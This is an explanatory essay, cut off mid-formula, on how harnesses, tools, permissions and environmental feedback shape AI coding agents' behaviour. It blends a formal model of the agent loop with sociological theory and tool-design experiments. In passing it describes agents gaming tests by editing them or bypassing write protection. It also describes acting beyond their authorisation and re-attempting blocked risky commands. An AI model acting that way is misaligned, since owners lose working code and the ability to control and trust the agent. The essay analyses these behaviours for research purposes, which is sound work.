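# How tools, permissions and environmental feedback shape the behaviour of AI agents

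## The parts of an AI agent and how they produce an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. A language model by itself reads and produces text, but tools let it run programs, change files, send messages, and carry on for dozens of steps without a person typing anything. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that coding agents came into wide use in early 2025 and then spread beyond software engineering. It cites a survey which found that a fifth of quantitative social scientists were using them regularly in February and March 2026.

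An agent acts with a particular set of tools and permissions, and it receives results after each action. When it does something its owner did not want, people tend to look for the cause in the instruction it was given or in the training of its model. How much of its behaviour comes from its tools, permissions and results is an open question, and it is hard to ask until the parts of an agent have separate names.

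### One turn of the loop

Suppose a program that logs users in is failing its tests, and its owner types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" to a coding agent. This example comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

Before the model does anything, a separate program called the harness assembles a text for it to read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of this text for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex: standing instructions, a definition of each tool, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command, any rules the user has saved in a file, a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request. The definition of the Codex shell tool, which runs typed commands, is text consisting of a name, a short description and some fields to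 fill in, such as the command and a time limit.

The model then produces text. If part of that text is in the set format of a tool call, the harness extracts it. In Anthropic's example the call is for `npm test`, the command that runs the tests. Before running anything, the harness checks the call against its permission settings, which determine whether it runs the command, pauses for the owner's approval, or refuses. Here it runs the command, three tests fail, and the harness adds the output to the end of the text and sends it all back to the model. That completes one turn. On the second turn the model calls for the contents of the program and its test file. On the third it edits the program and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop stops. If the developer had set a cap of two turns, the run would have ended before the edit.

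The model's parameters don't change during a job, as Gunsilius and colleagues point out, so anything the agent learns has to be in the text or in a file it can reopen. The text usually only grows, and Bolin notes that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. But when the text nears the maximum length the model can take, the harness replaces it with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost at that point, which means an agent can stop following a rule because the summary left it out.

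Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, the slogan "agent = model + harness" became popular in early 2026 through a series of engineering posts by Trivedy at LangChain, a maker of agent software. Many writers define the harness as everything except the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes the file system and even the choice of model.

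That is too broad to help explain behaviour. It's better to use "harness" for the software that supplies the instructions and tools, runs the tool calls and returns the results, and "environment" for whatever those calls reach, including the files, the test suite, the network, and the people and other agents who answer. A failing test is part of the environment, but the harness determines whether the model gets the full error or a one-line summary.

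### The loop as a formula

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early and influential design for language-model agents, described the agent as following a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in light of everything so far. They put all that the model reads into a single context. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) writes the goal as an input of its own, which makes it possible to hold the goal still while something else varies. Splitting off the harness's standing text as well gives

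$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid g, d, h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, which is either a tool call or the closing message. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different actions on different runs. $\pi$ is the policy, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which were fixed during training. $g$ is the stated goal, "Fix the failing tests", and $d$ is the text the harness supplies at the start, including tool definitions and any description of permissions. Each $o$ is an observation, the text the environment returns through the harness, and $h_t$ is the history of actions and observations up to that point.

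The formula covers only the model's half of a turn. For the other half, write $A$ for the agent's access, that is, what it is technically able to do, and $E_A$ for the way the environment and harness respond to an action under that access:

$$o_{t+1} \sim E_A(\,\cdot \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

Multiplying the two halves over all $T$ steps gives the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, the full sequence of actions and results in one run:

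$$P(\tau) = P(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, d, h_t)\; E_A(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Nothing comes back after the closing message, so the last $E_A$ equals one. Training affects the agent's behaviour through $\theta$, the stated goal through $g$, and the surroundings through $d$, $A$ and $E$.

The model reads tool definitions and results as text, so a change of wording can change its next action even if nothing in the environment has changed. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2026) gives the example of a risky command. One harness runs the command and reports that it failed, while another stops it and reports that it was blocked. The model has made the same attempt in both cases but has different evidence about what happened.

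Access works differently because it limits actions regardless of what the model outputs. The model can emit any call, but the call is not carried out if the agent lacks permission. Such a limit can in principle leave $\pi$ unchanged, but it usually also adds to the text the model reads. Codex describes its sandbox (the confined area in which commands run) to the model before the first turn. Anthropic has the harness return a rejection message after a refused call, and the model then "typically attempts a different approach" or reports that it could not proceed. A permission setting therefore often both blocks actions and changes the model's input, so an experimenter who changes the setting has to determine which of these produced the effect.

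The last route is through what can happen next. Each result rules out some continuations and makes others possible, and the model conditions its later actions on the result it got. When Yao and colleagues manually reviewed failed runs on a question-answering task, they attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing or nothing helpful, after which the model had trouble recovering. That was a 2022 model, and newer ones may well recover better, but a small difference at step 3 can still leave two runs in quite different situations by step 30.

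Yi and Song tried to measure this drift. They held the task, the model and the random seed fixed, varied the harness in six ways, and asked the model to forecast how the job would go over the next several steps. They then sorted 840 matched pairs of steps by how much the two forecasts differed on the state of the task and its likely failures. The model's recommended next action differed in kind at a rate of 0.280 in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap and 0.595 in the quarter with the largest. This evidence is only suggestive. The controlled part of the study has eight tasks, and the forecasts are imagined continuations rather than live runs. The model also produces its beliefs about the task and its recommendations at the same time, so the beliefs may not cause the recommendations.

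### Access and authorisation

An agent's access is what it is able to do. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command its user could run at the terminal, subject to the permission mode. Authorisation is what the people responsible have allowed, and it is normally narrower than access. The owner who asked for a repair to `auth.ts` presumably did not mean to let the agent publish the code or go through her email.

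Security researchers distinguish between having a tool and being authorized to use it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) states, "Tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed", and adds that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to somebody. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can put together a valid order to a stockbroker although its limits forbid it to place one. It also holds that telling an agent its role in a prompt may steer it but does not create an enforceable boundary.

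In the formula, a limit that software enforces is part of $A$. A limit that is only written down is part of $g$ or $d$, and the model may or may not follow it. If a limit is neither enforced nor written down, it is not among the inputs, and the agent will respect it only if training gave the model a decent sense of what owners want. Most of what an owner would object to is probably in this last category, since nobody lists everything that a repair job does not include. Overreach, which means acting beyond what the user asked for or allowed while pursuing the user's own task, can happen only when the agent's access exceeds its authorisation.

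Enforcement can also cover less than it appears to. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools the user adds from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to supply their own guardrails.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. In the formula, a propensity is the probability that $\pi$ gives to a kind of action in given circumstances. A coding agent with a shell can delete failing tests, but we can't infer from that alone how often it does.

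Propensities have measurable effects on performance, separate from those of capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) built benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions outside one's competence. It found that systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in performance because their propensities differed. A model's propensities can also change with its setup. The method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* moves a system up and down a scale by changing only its system prompt, the harness's standing instructions. A measure of how often a model tampers with tests is of little use without a description of the tools and permissions it had at the time.

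Blocking an action does not necessarily change the model's tendency to attempt it either. Yi and Song used a harness that intercepted high-risk commands and found that in 42 of 60 cases, the model proposed a risky action of the same class within three steps of the block.

Small tendencies matter because runs are long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance at each step of editing a test it should leave alone. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one edit is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If a change in the surroundings halves the rate per step, the chance falls to about 39%. Real steps are not independent, since each depends on the history, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

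### The same job in three settings

In a hypothetical example, the same model gets the repair job in three settings, with the same request each time. One failing test passes only if a login expires after 30 minutes, but the program sets 60, and nothing in the files shows which number the owner wants.

In the first setting, the agent's only tool is a shell. The model reads both files and finds the mismatch. The agent can make the test pass by changing 60 to 30 in the program or 30 to 60 in the test. Either way, it can truthfully report that all tests pass. It could also ask the owner in its closing message which number is right, but that would end the run before the job is done.

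If the agent also has a tool for asking a person, such as the question tool built into Claude Code, the trajectory can differ from the earlier one as soon as the mismatch turns up. The model asks, the owner replies that 30 minutes is a security rule, and the reply is added to the history. No shell command could have produced that information. However, a model with a low propensity to ask may behave just as it did with the shell alone.

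If the question tool is removed again and the test files are write-protected, the run may match the shell-only run until the model tries to edit the test and gets an error. The model can then change the program, report that it is stuck, or look for a workaround, such as removing the protection or changing the test settings so that the faulty test never runs. On many systems, the account that owns a file can make it writable again with one command. If the agent runs under that account, it still has the access needed to change the test files, and the protection is only a hint that it isn't authorised to. If the agent runs under a different account, the protection may actually stop it. If the harness mentions the protected files in its opening text, the model may never try to edit them.

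The write protection doesn't necessarily lead to a better result. If the test was out of date and the owner wanted 60 minutes, the protection steered the agent towards the wrong repair.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim about an agent's surroundings is that different tools, permissions or feedback lead to different actions, even when the model and the stated goal stay the same. In its basic form, this is almost certainly true, since an agent that ignored test results could not repair a program. The questions worth studying are how large the changes are and whether they extend to behaviour people care about, such as overreach, or only to minor choices, such as which file the agent opens first.

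*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how stored notes about a user affect the sources that models cite. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials with fixed search results, and only the notes varied. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Such a note is nearly an instruction, so it arguably belongs with the stated goal. The effect of a note identifying the user as a Republican is more informative, because the note shifted the citations to the right even though it contained no request about sources.

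Showing that harnesses matter does not settle the strong claim that an agent's surroundings matter more than its stated goals, because the harness delivers the stated goal along with everything else. Some recent writing sounds close to the strong claim. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says agency is "not located in the model alone", and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* says the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. But both compare the harness with the model, not surroundings with goals.

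Testing the strong claim would mean varying the goal and the surroundings in the same experiment and comparing their effects, which have no common unit. Changing the goal from "fix the tests" to "delete the project" will affect behaviour more than any choice of tools, while changing it to "please fix the tests" will matter less than almost any change of tools. So the claim can only be true or false over a stated range of goals and surroundings. The effects may also not simply add up, because a tool for asking questions makes a difference only if training has left the model inclined to use it. A test is also a kind of surrounding, and a model that recognises one (evaluation awareness) may act differently there than in a deployment the test only partly resembles.

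## Sociological and material accounts of action

Long before software agents existed, psychologists, anthropologists and sociologists disagreed about how much of what people do comes from their surroundings. Several argued from small, closely described cases, such as an ant on a beach, a photocopier, a door and an airliner cockpit. None was writing about language-model agents, so a prediction about agents drawn from their work is an inference, except where a recent paper makes the link.

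### The ant and the beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the example of an ant walking home across a beach to argue that surroundings shape behaviour. The ant angles up a steep dune, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular, and Simon remarks that a skier, a boat tacking between islands or a student searching for a proof might leave a similar one. The ant knows roughly where home is, but it can't see far, so it deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon concluded that the complexity of the path lies in the beach, and that another small creature with the same home might well follow much the same route.

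He meant this as an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by whether a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, account for what the ant does. He then substituted "man" for "ant", but limited the claim to thinking and counted a person's memory as part of the environment that the person adapts to.

The second hedge matters a lot for a language model, because the model's parameters hold much of what it learned in training. If all of that counts as environment, the hypothesis is very hard to refute, because there is hardly any agent left. If it counts as part of the agent, we would expect two capable models with the same request, tools and files to act in similar ways, and to differ mainly where one of them finds the task difficult.

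Weizenbaum (1975), a computer scientist and critic of artificial intelligence, quoted the ant passage as an example of science distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete account. This criticism seems too harsh on Simon, who said that behaviour reflects the outer environment in the light of the person's goals. But it is a fair criticism of readings that leave out the goals, since an ant with its nest elsewhere would leave a different track on the same beach. Simon also still thought that processes inside the head mattered. *Models of Environment* (2016) notes that he preferred symbolic models of thought to theories of situated action, even though his ant later became a classic example for people who hold that the mind extends into the world.

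### What surroundings offer, and to whom

Whereas Simon's beach is the same for every creature that walks on it, James Gibson, a psychologist of perception, described surroundings relative to a particular animal. He coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s. His best-known definition, in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), is what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface affords standing if it is level, flat, wide and rigid enough, and how rigid it must be depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. The affordance exists whether or not the animal notices or needs it. Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without first seeing neutral shapes and working out a use for them. On this account, the surroundings determine what an animal can do but not which of those things it does.

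Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988). He used it more narrowly, mostly to mean the uses of a thing that a user can see. For example, people expect to push a door with a flat plate and pull one with a handle, so they make mistakes when a door with a handle has to be pushed. He later called the visible cue a "signifier" and kept "affordance" for the possibility itself. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, explain that he needed the distinction to account for false and hidden cues.

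Pafla and colleagues extend Gibson's idea to software, writing that environments offer possibilities for action to agents "human or AI". However, their argument is about how people come to understand a language model's answers, and their paper does not test what agents do.

A coding agent with a shell illustrates the difference between Gibson's and Norman's senses of affordance. The agent may be able to make a protected file writable even though no tool description mentions this. That possibility is an affordance in Gibson's sense, and one would expect the agent's range of conduct to depend on its access, whether or not that access is described. Norman's sense suggests that, within this range, the agent will favour whatever the names and descriptions of its tools make prominent. Experiments on tool design can test the second prediction by changing the wording while keeping the capabilities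 the same.

### Plans as resources

In the 1980s, many researchers in artificial intelligence thought of purposeful action as carrying out a plan. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman disputed this in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a thesis she wrote at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It opens by comparing two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and keeps to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to the destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action, including planned action, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's.

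Suchman's case study was a large photocopier with a computerised "expert help system", which treated users' actions as evidence of an underlying plan. She recorded first-time users working in pairs and compared what they said and did with the small part of it that the machine could detect, such as a pressed button or a closed cover. Some users made mistakes that neither they nor the machine detected, because the mistaken action had put the machine into a state that a correct action could also have produced. Suchman concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances both made the design possible and fundamentally limited it.

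Suchman argues that plans are resources people use when they act, and that plans are necessarily vague. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain. Instructions are similarly incomplete, and whoever follows them has to work out what they mean on the spot. She supports this with an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who asked students to write down everything that a short conversation had conveyed. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, because every explanation added something new to explain, and the students gave up. An owner who tried to list everything that "fix the failing tests" rules out would probably have the same problem.

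If Suchman is right, an agent's written plan should predict its steps poorly after an unexpected result, and two runs with the same plan should diverge as soon as their results differ. But an agent's plan usually stays in the text that the model reads before every action, so the agent might stick to an outdated plan more than a person would stick to one held in memory. An experimenter could test this by deleting the plan halfway through some runs and comparing what follows with runs that keep it.

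Suchman also gives a reason to be careful with transcripts. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, not knowing that his answers were random. They still found sensible advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. Suchman used this result to explain why people had found DOCTOR, an early chatbot by Weizenbaum, so intelligent. Someone who finds a strategy in a finished trajectory could be making the same mistake as the students. Reading more transcripts won't fix that, but it might help to change the circumstances and see whether the supposed strategy still predicts the next action.

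### Scripts and door-closers

An AI agent acts through tools that someone has designed. In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist of technology, argued that designers imagine the people who will use an object, including their skills and motives, and build those assumptions into the object as a "script".

One of her cases is a solar lighting kit for places without mains electricity. The designers wanted a kit that users couldn't damage, so they gave it fixed-length wires, non-standard plugs and a control device that cut the power to protect the battery. In French Polynesia, an electrician tired of complaints about the cuts wired a bypass around the control device. So a script can shape what users do without fully determining it. By the same reasoning, a software agent's behaviour should partly reflect what its tools' designers assumed about the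 user, including assumptions they made with humans in mind.

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), which draws on Akrich's work, the sociologist Bruno Latour starts from a notice on a door in Paris one freezing February. It said that the automatic door-closer was "on strike" and asked people to shut the door. He then compares ways of keeping a door shut. People forget to close it. A porter could do it, but somebody has to pay him and make sure he stays at his post. A strong spring shuts the door every time but slams it, so regular visitors learn to go through quickly and at a distance from each other, while strangers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but Latour's small nephews and his grandmother couldn't push hard enough to open the door.

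A device that takes over work from people also requires certain behaviour of them. Latour, following Akrich, calls this "prescription". He argues that sociologists can't explain orderly behaviour by norms alone because hinges, springs and seat belts produce much of it. To find out how much work a device does, he recommends imagining what people or other devices would have to do if it weren't there. With a software agent, an experimenter can test this by removing a tool and running the job again.

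Latour also describes a gradient from words to things. Road engineers can slow traffic with a sign, a man waving a flag, a machine that waves the flag, or a bump in the road. Drivers can ignore the sign, but they break their suspension if they ignore the bump. People also find ways round physical devices. Latour was annoyed by his car's seat belt warning and had his mechanics disconnect the sensor. A similar gradient runs from a sentence in an agent's instructions to a limit on its access. An enforced limit will probably hold where a sentence sometimes fails, but agents will probably find ways round some enforced limits too.

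In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) use Suchman's and Akrich's ideas to interpret 14 interviews with people who design and govern AI used to combat human trafficking. They argue that developers' ethical concerns take shape as developers work with particular data, tools and institutions, and that a worry about privacy may affect a conversation without changing the system. Their argument may help explain why an agent's environment has some safeguards and lacks others, but it is not evidence of how the agent will act there.

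### How a cockpit remembers

Akrich and Latour treat action as shared between people and devices. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, did the same for thinking in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). As an airliner slows down to land, the crew extend the flaps and slats on its wings in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. One pilot works out the weight, finds the card for that weight in a booklet and puts it where both pilots can see it. The pilots then move small markers, called speed bugs, to the speeds on the card around the rim of the airspeed dial. After that, they can glance at where the needle is relative to the bugs and don't have to recall the numbers.

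Hutchins said that the bugs change the pilots' task from recalling numbers to judging positions, rather than simply helping them remember. The memory for speeds belongs to the whole arrangement of cards, markers, talk and people, so a psychologist who tested only the pilots would miss most of it.

Hutchins's account applies to agents more easily than most of the others, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the harness gives it again. *Externalization in LLM Agents* similarly locates agency partly outside the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a section on whether researchers should study the model, the system or the environment. Hutchins's account implies that an agent given a new model should keep some of its old habits if its notes and tools stay the same, and that losing its notes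 may change an agent more than its owner expects.

### Goals that change on the way

In all of these accounts the goal is fixed. The ant wants to get home and the pilots want to land. Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist, argued in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) that goals also change during the work. He describes a back-and-forth between "resistance", where the material world fails to do what people intended, and "accommodation", where people change the equipment, their way of working or the goal itself in response.

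His best-known example is Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber, a vessel of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Glaser hoped to study cosmic rays in a small laboratory, away from the big teams at particle accelerators. But he couldn't get the chamber to fire at the moment a cosmic ray passed through. After several attempts to solve this problem, he took his chambers to accelerators and ended up doing the kind of large-scale physics he had wanted to avoid.

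A software agent's stated goal usually remains in the text word for word, but the aim that best explains its actions may drift. After several failures, "repair the login program" can become "get the test command to report success". Following Pickering, one would look for such shifts right after a failure. He would also say that nobody can predict them from the goal or the obstacle.

Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, argued in *Sociomaterial Practices* (2007) that the social and the material do not exist without each other, so they are not two separate things that affect each other. One of her examples is a small investment firm where all the staff carried BlackBerrys, early phones that delivered email as soon as it arrived. Anyone could in principle ignore a message, but each knew that the others had received it, so they came to expect quick answers and checked their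 phones in the evenings and at weekends. Neither the phone nor the staff's sense of duty explains this alone, and Orlikowski thought that the two had formed together.

In their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) present sociomaterial work as a challenge to separating technologies from the practices through which people develop and use them. Johnson (2026) applies a similar view directly to agents in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating generative AI. Johnson argues that behaviour emerges through path-dependent interaction with prompts, memory, tools and context, and that a test helps to produce the behaviour it measures. If this is right, a statement such as "this model respects file permissions" is incomplete unless it also names the harness, tools and people around the model.

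### Treating people and things alike

Latour describes hinges and porters in the same terms, as actors that do things. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, two sociologists of science, attacked this habit in their essay *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). Their main target was a study by Latour's colleague Michel Callon, about an attempt to farm scallops in Saint-Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. Callon described the researchers as negotiating with both the fishermen and the scallops, whose larvae had to attach to collectors the researchers had put in the water.

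Collins and Yearley asked how a sociologist could know what the scallops did. Relying on marine biologists gives back to scientists the authority that sociologists of science had set out to question, while a sociologist who relies on his own account is doing marine biology without the training. They concluded that the seemingly radical method produces an ordinary account of scallops by someone with no special authority to give it.

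Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that they had not claimed scallops were like people. They wanted a vocabulary that did not settle in advance what belongs to nature and what belongs to society, because that division is one of the things scientists and engineers are working out. Pickering answered instead that an observer can describe, step by step, how the researchers found out what the material world would do, without claiming to know it before they did. Unlike Latour, he attributed intention only to people, since scientists aim at a future state of affairs and scallops do not.

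The worry about authority is less serious for most of an agent's surroundings, because a researcher can read the harness's code, change a line and see what happens, which isn't possible with a scallop. It is more serious for the model, because even its developers can only partly explain why it produced a given action.

Whether a shared vocabulary for the model and its environment is useful depends on the purpose. Both can be described as turning a history into a probability distribution over what comes next, which is convenient for formal description but obscures an important difference. Rewording the goal can directly change what the model does with a given history, but it doesn't change what a file permission allows. Anyone who wants to change an agent's behaviour therefore needs to know whether they are dealing with the model or the environment.

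### Can an experiment vary one part alone?

Orlikowski's view seems to rule out experiments on how much of behaviour comes from the surroundings. If the social and the material do not exist apart, nobody can hold one fixed and vary the other, and the question has no answer. Critics took this as a reason to reject sociomateriality. Alistair Mutch, for instance, complained in 2013 that the approach makes it hard to say what any particular feature of a technology does.

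Philosophers have had a parallel argument about whether thinking takes place partly outside the head. Pafla and colleagues report the objection that such views "confuse cause and constitution". The objectors say a notebook may influence my thinking without being part of it, because a cause comes before its effect, whereas the marble that makes up a statue exists at the same time as the statue. The reply is that processes are made up of things over time. A Mexican wave consists of people standing up and sitting down, each prompted by their neighbours, and the moving pattern in turn shapes when people expect to stand.

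That reply may well be right about waves, but it doesn't rule out experiments. One could empty a block of seats and see whether the wave crosses the gap. The wave would still consist of people and seats together.

Researchers have separated two things that normally come together, what a partner is and what people believe it is. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the experimenters either told participants the truth about which it was or lied. The bots were better at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told that they faced a bot, so the effect of the partner's identity depended on what participants believed about it.

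This dependence is, I think, what the inseparability claim gets right, and it can be put in numbers.

Suppose a coding agent faces an ambiguous repair and guesses at what the owner wants in 90% of runs (all figures here are invented). Adding "ask me if you're unsure" to the request lowers this to 80%. Adding only a tool for asking questions lowers it to 70%. Adding both lowers it to 10%.

| | No question tool | Question tool |
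|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90% | 70% |
| Request with "ask me if you're unsure" | 80% | 10% |

The total drop is 80 points. If the sentence comes first, it accounts for 10 points and the tool for 70. If the tool comes first, it accounts for 20 and the sentence for 60. The tool's share therefore depends on the order. Psychologists faced the same problem when they argued over whether character or situation explains what people do. But all four cells can be measured, and an owner deciding whether to add the tool needs only the two cells in the relevant row.

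Paul Leonardi, who studies technology at work, offered a middle position in 2011. He treated human and material agency as distinct but overlapping, like roof tiles. On this view, people who feel constrained by a technology change either their routines or the technology. This position allows for experiments, and it fits software agents better than full inseparability does, because a harness and a model are separate programs that engineers routinely swap.

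Johnson's point about tests still holds. An experimenter who sets up the four cells has also built a setting, and the results have been shown only for that setting until somebody repeats the work elsewhere. This limits how far the results can be generalised, but it gives no reason to doubt that the experiment varied what it was meant to vary.

### Where an agent is unlike a practitioner

Most of these accounts describe people or ants, which have bodies and can look around. An agent perceives its surroundings mostly as text, although some agents also take in screenshots. Suchman's traveller can do without a detailed map because they can look at the terrain. An agent receives the terrain through the same channel as the map, and only if it makes a call that returns it. A person walking through an office might happen to notice that a colleague looks alarmed, but an agent won't see a log file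 unless it asks for it.

This also weakens the case for applying Gibson's theory as he stated it. In his account, animals perceive affordances in the light around them, while an agent mostly relies on a written description or on what it learned in training about similar systems. Norman's signifiers are a closer match. A false description can mislead an agent completely if nothing else it reads contradicts it.

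Researchers can also return an agent to an earlier state, which they can't do with a photocopier user, because she would remember her mistake. Yasseri and colleagues describe a study by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles, with or without automatic help in steering and braking. The researchers had to follow how people gave way to each other over successive rounds, and again after switching off the help, because it had affected how people treated each other. With an agent, a researcher can restore the files and text as they stood at step 12, change one tool description and run the rest a hundred times with each version. Suchman had to argue from single episodes that circumstances shaped what people did, but researchers studying agents can compare how often a behaviour occurs with each version. The method is limited because researchers can't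 reset live websites or human colleagues to an earlier state.

Bodily skill is a harder comparison. Suchman, drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, describes a blind man who stops noticing his cane and feels only the kerb. When equipment breaks, skilled people start to attend to it and formulate rules. A model can produce a correct shell command without first stating any rule, which looks a little like skill. But it learned from written records, and would encounter both a working cane and a broken one as text. There is no obvious reason to expect it to switch from fluent use to deliberation in the same way when a tool fails, so an account of human breakdowns shouldn't replace a study of how agents respond to errors.

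The people in these accounts also belong to a community, and an agent normally does not. The regulars at Latour's door had learned how to get through it by using it many times, and they could warn each other. Unless someone saves notes, an agent starts every job without experience of that particular setting, though it may have read about many similar ones. The people in Suchman's studies also have to answer to one another over time for what they do, and this may be much of what keeps their improvisation within bounds. An agent can explain itself in a closing message, but it normally has no standing among colleagues to lose. Yasseri and colleagues warn that a pattern familiar from human interaction may rest on different processes when a machine takes part. For example, an agent that asks before it deletes a file may look like a considerate colleague, but only a test under a different harness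 can show whether it would ask there too.

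## How the design of tools changes what an agent does

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) set out to build a better programming agent, and their paper, *SWE-agent*, became a well-known experiment on tool design. It argued that language models are a new kind of software user and that programs built for people don't suit them. A person can skim a long printout, but a model has to process every line, and irrelevant lines can make its work worse.

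In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, used a set of commands made for it. The search commands returned a short list of matches, or a prompt to narrow the search if there were more than 50. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result, and discarded any edit that a syntax checker found to be broken. The comparison agent had only a Linux shell, where it often had to rewrite a whole file to change a few lines and saw no output when the command succeeded.

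Both agents worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports for Python programs. An agent solves a task if its repair passes tests the agent hasn't seen. SWE-agent solved 18.0% and the shell agent 7.3%, an often-quoted gain of 10.7 percentage points. But in that comparison, only SWE-agent's prompt included a worked example of a repair. The gap was 7 points when both prompts had an example and 9 when neither did.

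Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time. The share of tasks the agent solved fell by 7.7 percentage points without the edit command and by 3 points without the syntax checker. When the search tool showed matches one by one, as many editors for people do, the agent tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget. It solved 12.0% of the tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no search tool. A gap of 3 points is only nine tasks, so the smaller effects may be noise.

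This experiment changed the agent's capabilities as well as how they were presented. The syntax checker, for instance, gave the agent a warning it would otherwise have got only by running the program. The result is also old. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that a later program of about 100 lines, which gives the model only a shell, solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. The tasks are not the same, but newer models clearly don't need special commands to repair programs.

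### Six sets of tools with matched capabilities

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to vary the presentation alone. They use "tool architecture" for the way a given set of capabilities is divided into tools and shown to the model. Their baseline was an agent with only a shell, and they compared it with five alternatives:

- The shell plus small tools for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing a string and creating a file.
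- The shell plus a search tool that takes a question in plain language and returns pieces of code.
- Python alone, so that the agent writes a block of code for everything it does.
- The shell plus a tool for recording hypotheses about the bug and how confident the agent is in each.
- The shell plus a scratchpad for free-form notes.

None of these was meant to let the agent do anything new. Each small tool has an equivalent shell command, and the search tool is a second copy of the same model that runs ordinary shell searches. In a sample of 100 Python actions, 97 did something the shell agents could also do, and the other three had syntax errors. The search tool differs most from using the shell directly, because the second copy does extra work and keeps its failed searches out of the main agent's text. The extra computation may explain some of that tool's effect.

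The study used three models: Qwen3Coder-30B, a small open model; Kimi K2.5, a larger open one; and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic. Stronger models were available by the time the study was published. Each model attempted 65 problems ten times with each of the six sets of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model's success rate was broadly similar across the six sets.

### Solving the same problem every time

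An owner who gives an agent similar jobs every day needs more than a good average. Xu and colleagues measured consistency with pass^k, the probability that $k$ attempts at the same problem all succeed. If an agent has made $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeeded, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

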